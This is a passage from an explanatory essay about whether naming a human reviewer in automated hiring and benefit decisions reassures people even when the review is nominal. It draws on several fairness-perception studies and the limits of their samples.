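The main worry is that mentioning a human reassures people even when the review is nominal. Several findings support this indirectly. Job seekers strongly favored systems with a human, although they knew nothing about how well that human did the job. Wang and colleagues also cite older research in which a chance to speak made people feel more fairly treated even when it came too late to change the decision. A nominal review might have the same effect.

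In the Kansas experiment, which offers more direct evidence, some participants read that the decision maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This raised ratings of fairness when the decision maker was a manager, with or without an algorithm. When it was an algorithm alone, participants did not believe the claim and their ratings fell sharply. Participants could not check the claim in either case. An organisation that wants to seem fair could therefore gain more by praising its reviewers than its software, whether or not the praise is true.

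Some employers in the ICO's study mistook rubber-stamping for decision support. They could have written "a manager decided" in every rejection letter and believed it was true. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) treats the findings as a strong signal that the regulator may take enforcement action, which would give employers a reason to check that such a claim is true before they make it.

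Leaving the human out also has drawbacks. In a separate study, Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and found that they wanted support in contesting decisions and a proper account of who was responsible. The kiosk users in the study by Aljuneidi and colleagues wanted to talk to someone before a decision, to explain their circumstances, and afterwards, to make an appeal easier. A letter that named no human role would not help with either. It might also encourage people to accept a mistake, if Chao and Choi are right that people tend to see AI as impartial.

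The case for mentioning the human is strongest when the organisation also describes what that person did. If the council tells Mrs Daly only that "a trained officer reviewed your claim", she has a reason to trust the council but nothing to dispute. If it also tells her "we did not open the letter of 18 August from your pension scheme", she knows exactly what to raise on the telephone. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that applicants can invoke an appeal but not a nominal human in the loop.

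Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, which used data from 4,250 people and three types of public decision, found that giving reasons made a decision seem fairer whether a person or a machine had made it. The Kansas researchers also found that a specific justification helped, such as that the applicant lacked a qualification others had. But a plausible reason can make a wrong decision look right unless it includes a fact the affected person can check, such as the £600 in Mrs Daly's letter.

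Employers may have little incentive to provide such detail. Piercy advises that the less a company discloses about its use of AI in hiring, the better for the company, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". He adds that disclosure exposes companies to legal action. If he is right, employers will mostly volunteer the reassuring sentence and omit the useful one unless the law requires both.

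### Whose reactions the experiments measure

Most participants in these experiments had nothing to lose. The people who read about holiday rentals judged a story about somebody else, and the job seekers chose between hypothetical systems in which appeals were free and instant. Mrs Daly had to wait eight weeks for her appeal and live on less money in the meantime. A person in that position may care more about getting the right award quickly than about who decides.

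*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Those assigned to the AI interviewer got more job offers and were more likely to start work and still be in the job a short time later. But human recruiters had the authority to hire in every group, so the experiment does not show how applicants respond to a human decision. The same review mentions two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which a manager's review after a rejection by AI improved applicants' view of the organisation, though this is not the same as giving them another chance at the job.

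Many samples also leave out the people most likely to face such decisions. Yurrita and colleagues recruited from richer countries, required good English, and used an online panel, which excludes anyone who does not use the internet. Just over half of their 223 participants had a degree, and only one had not finished high school. The 19 people in the Oxford laboratory had an average age of 29, and none was older than 60. Neither study provides much evidence about a 72-year-old housing-benefit claimant.

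The Finnish citizens were a representative sample, which avoids some of these problems. But if 1% of them had dealt with child-protection services, the sample would include only about 32 such people.

The wider literature has similar gaps. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2022 review of 58 studies of perceived algorithmic fairness. Almost all of the studies' data came from Western democracies. The studies also defined fairness differently, so their scores may not be comparable.

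People who depend on a public service may also react differently from people with alternatives. A job seeker who dislikes one employer's system can apply elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues say their results still need to be tested with people who cannot. Mrs Daly can get housing benefit only from her own council. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that this lack of choice is one reason even the civil servant in their study got a negative rating for benevolence.
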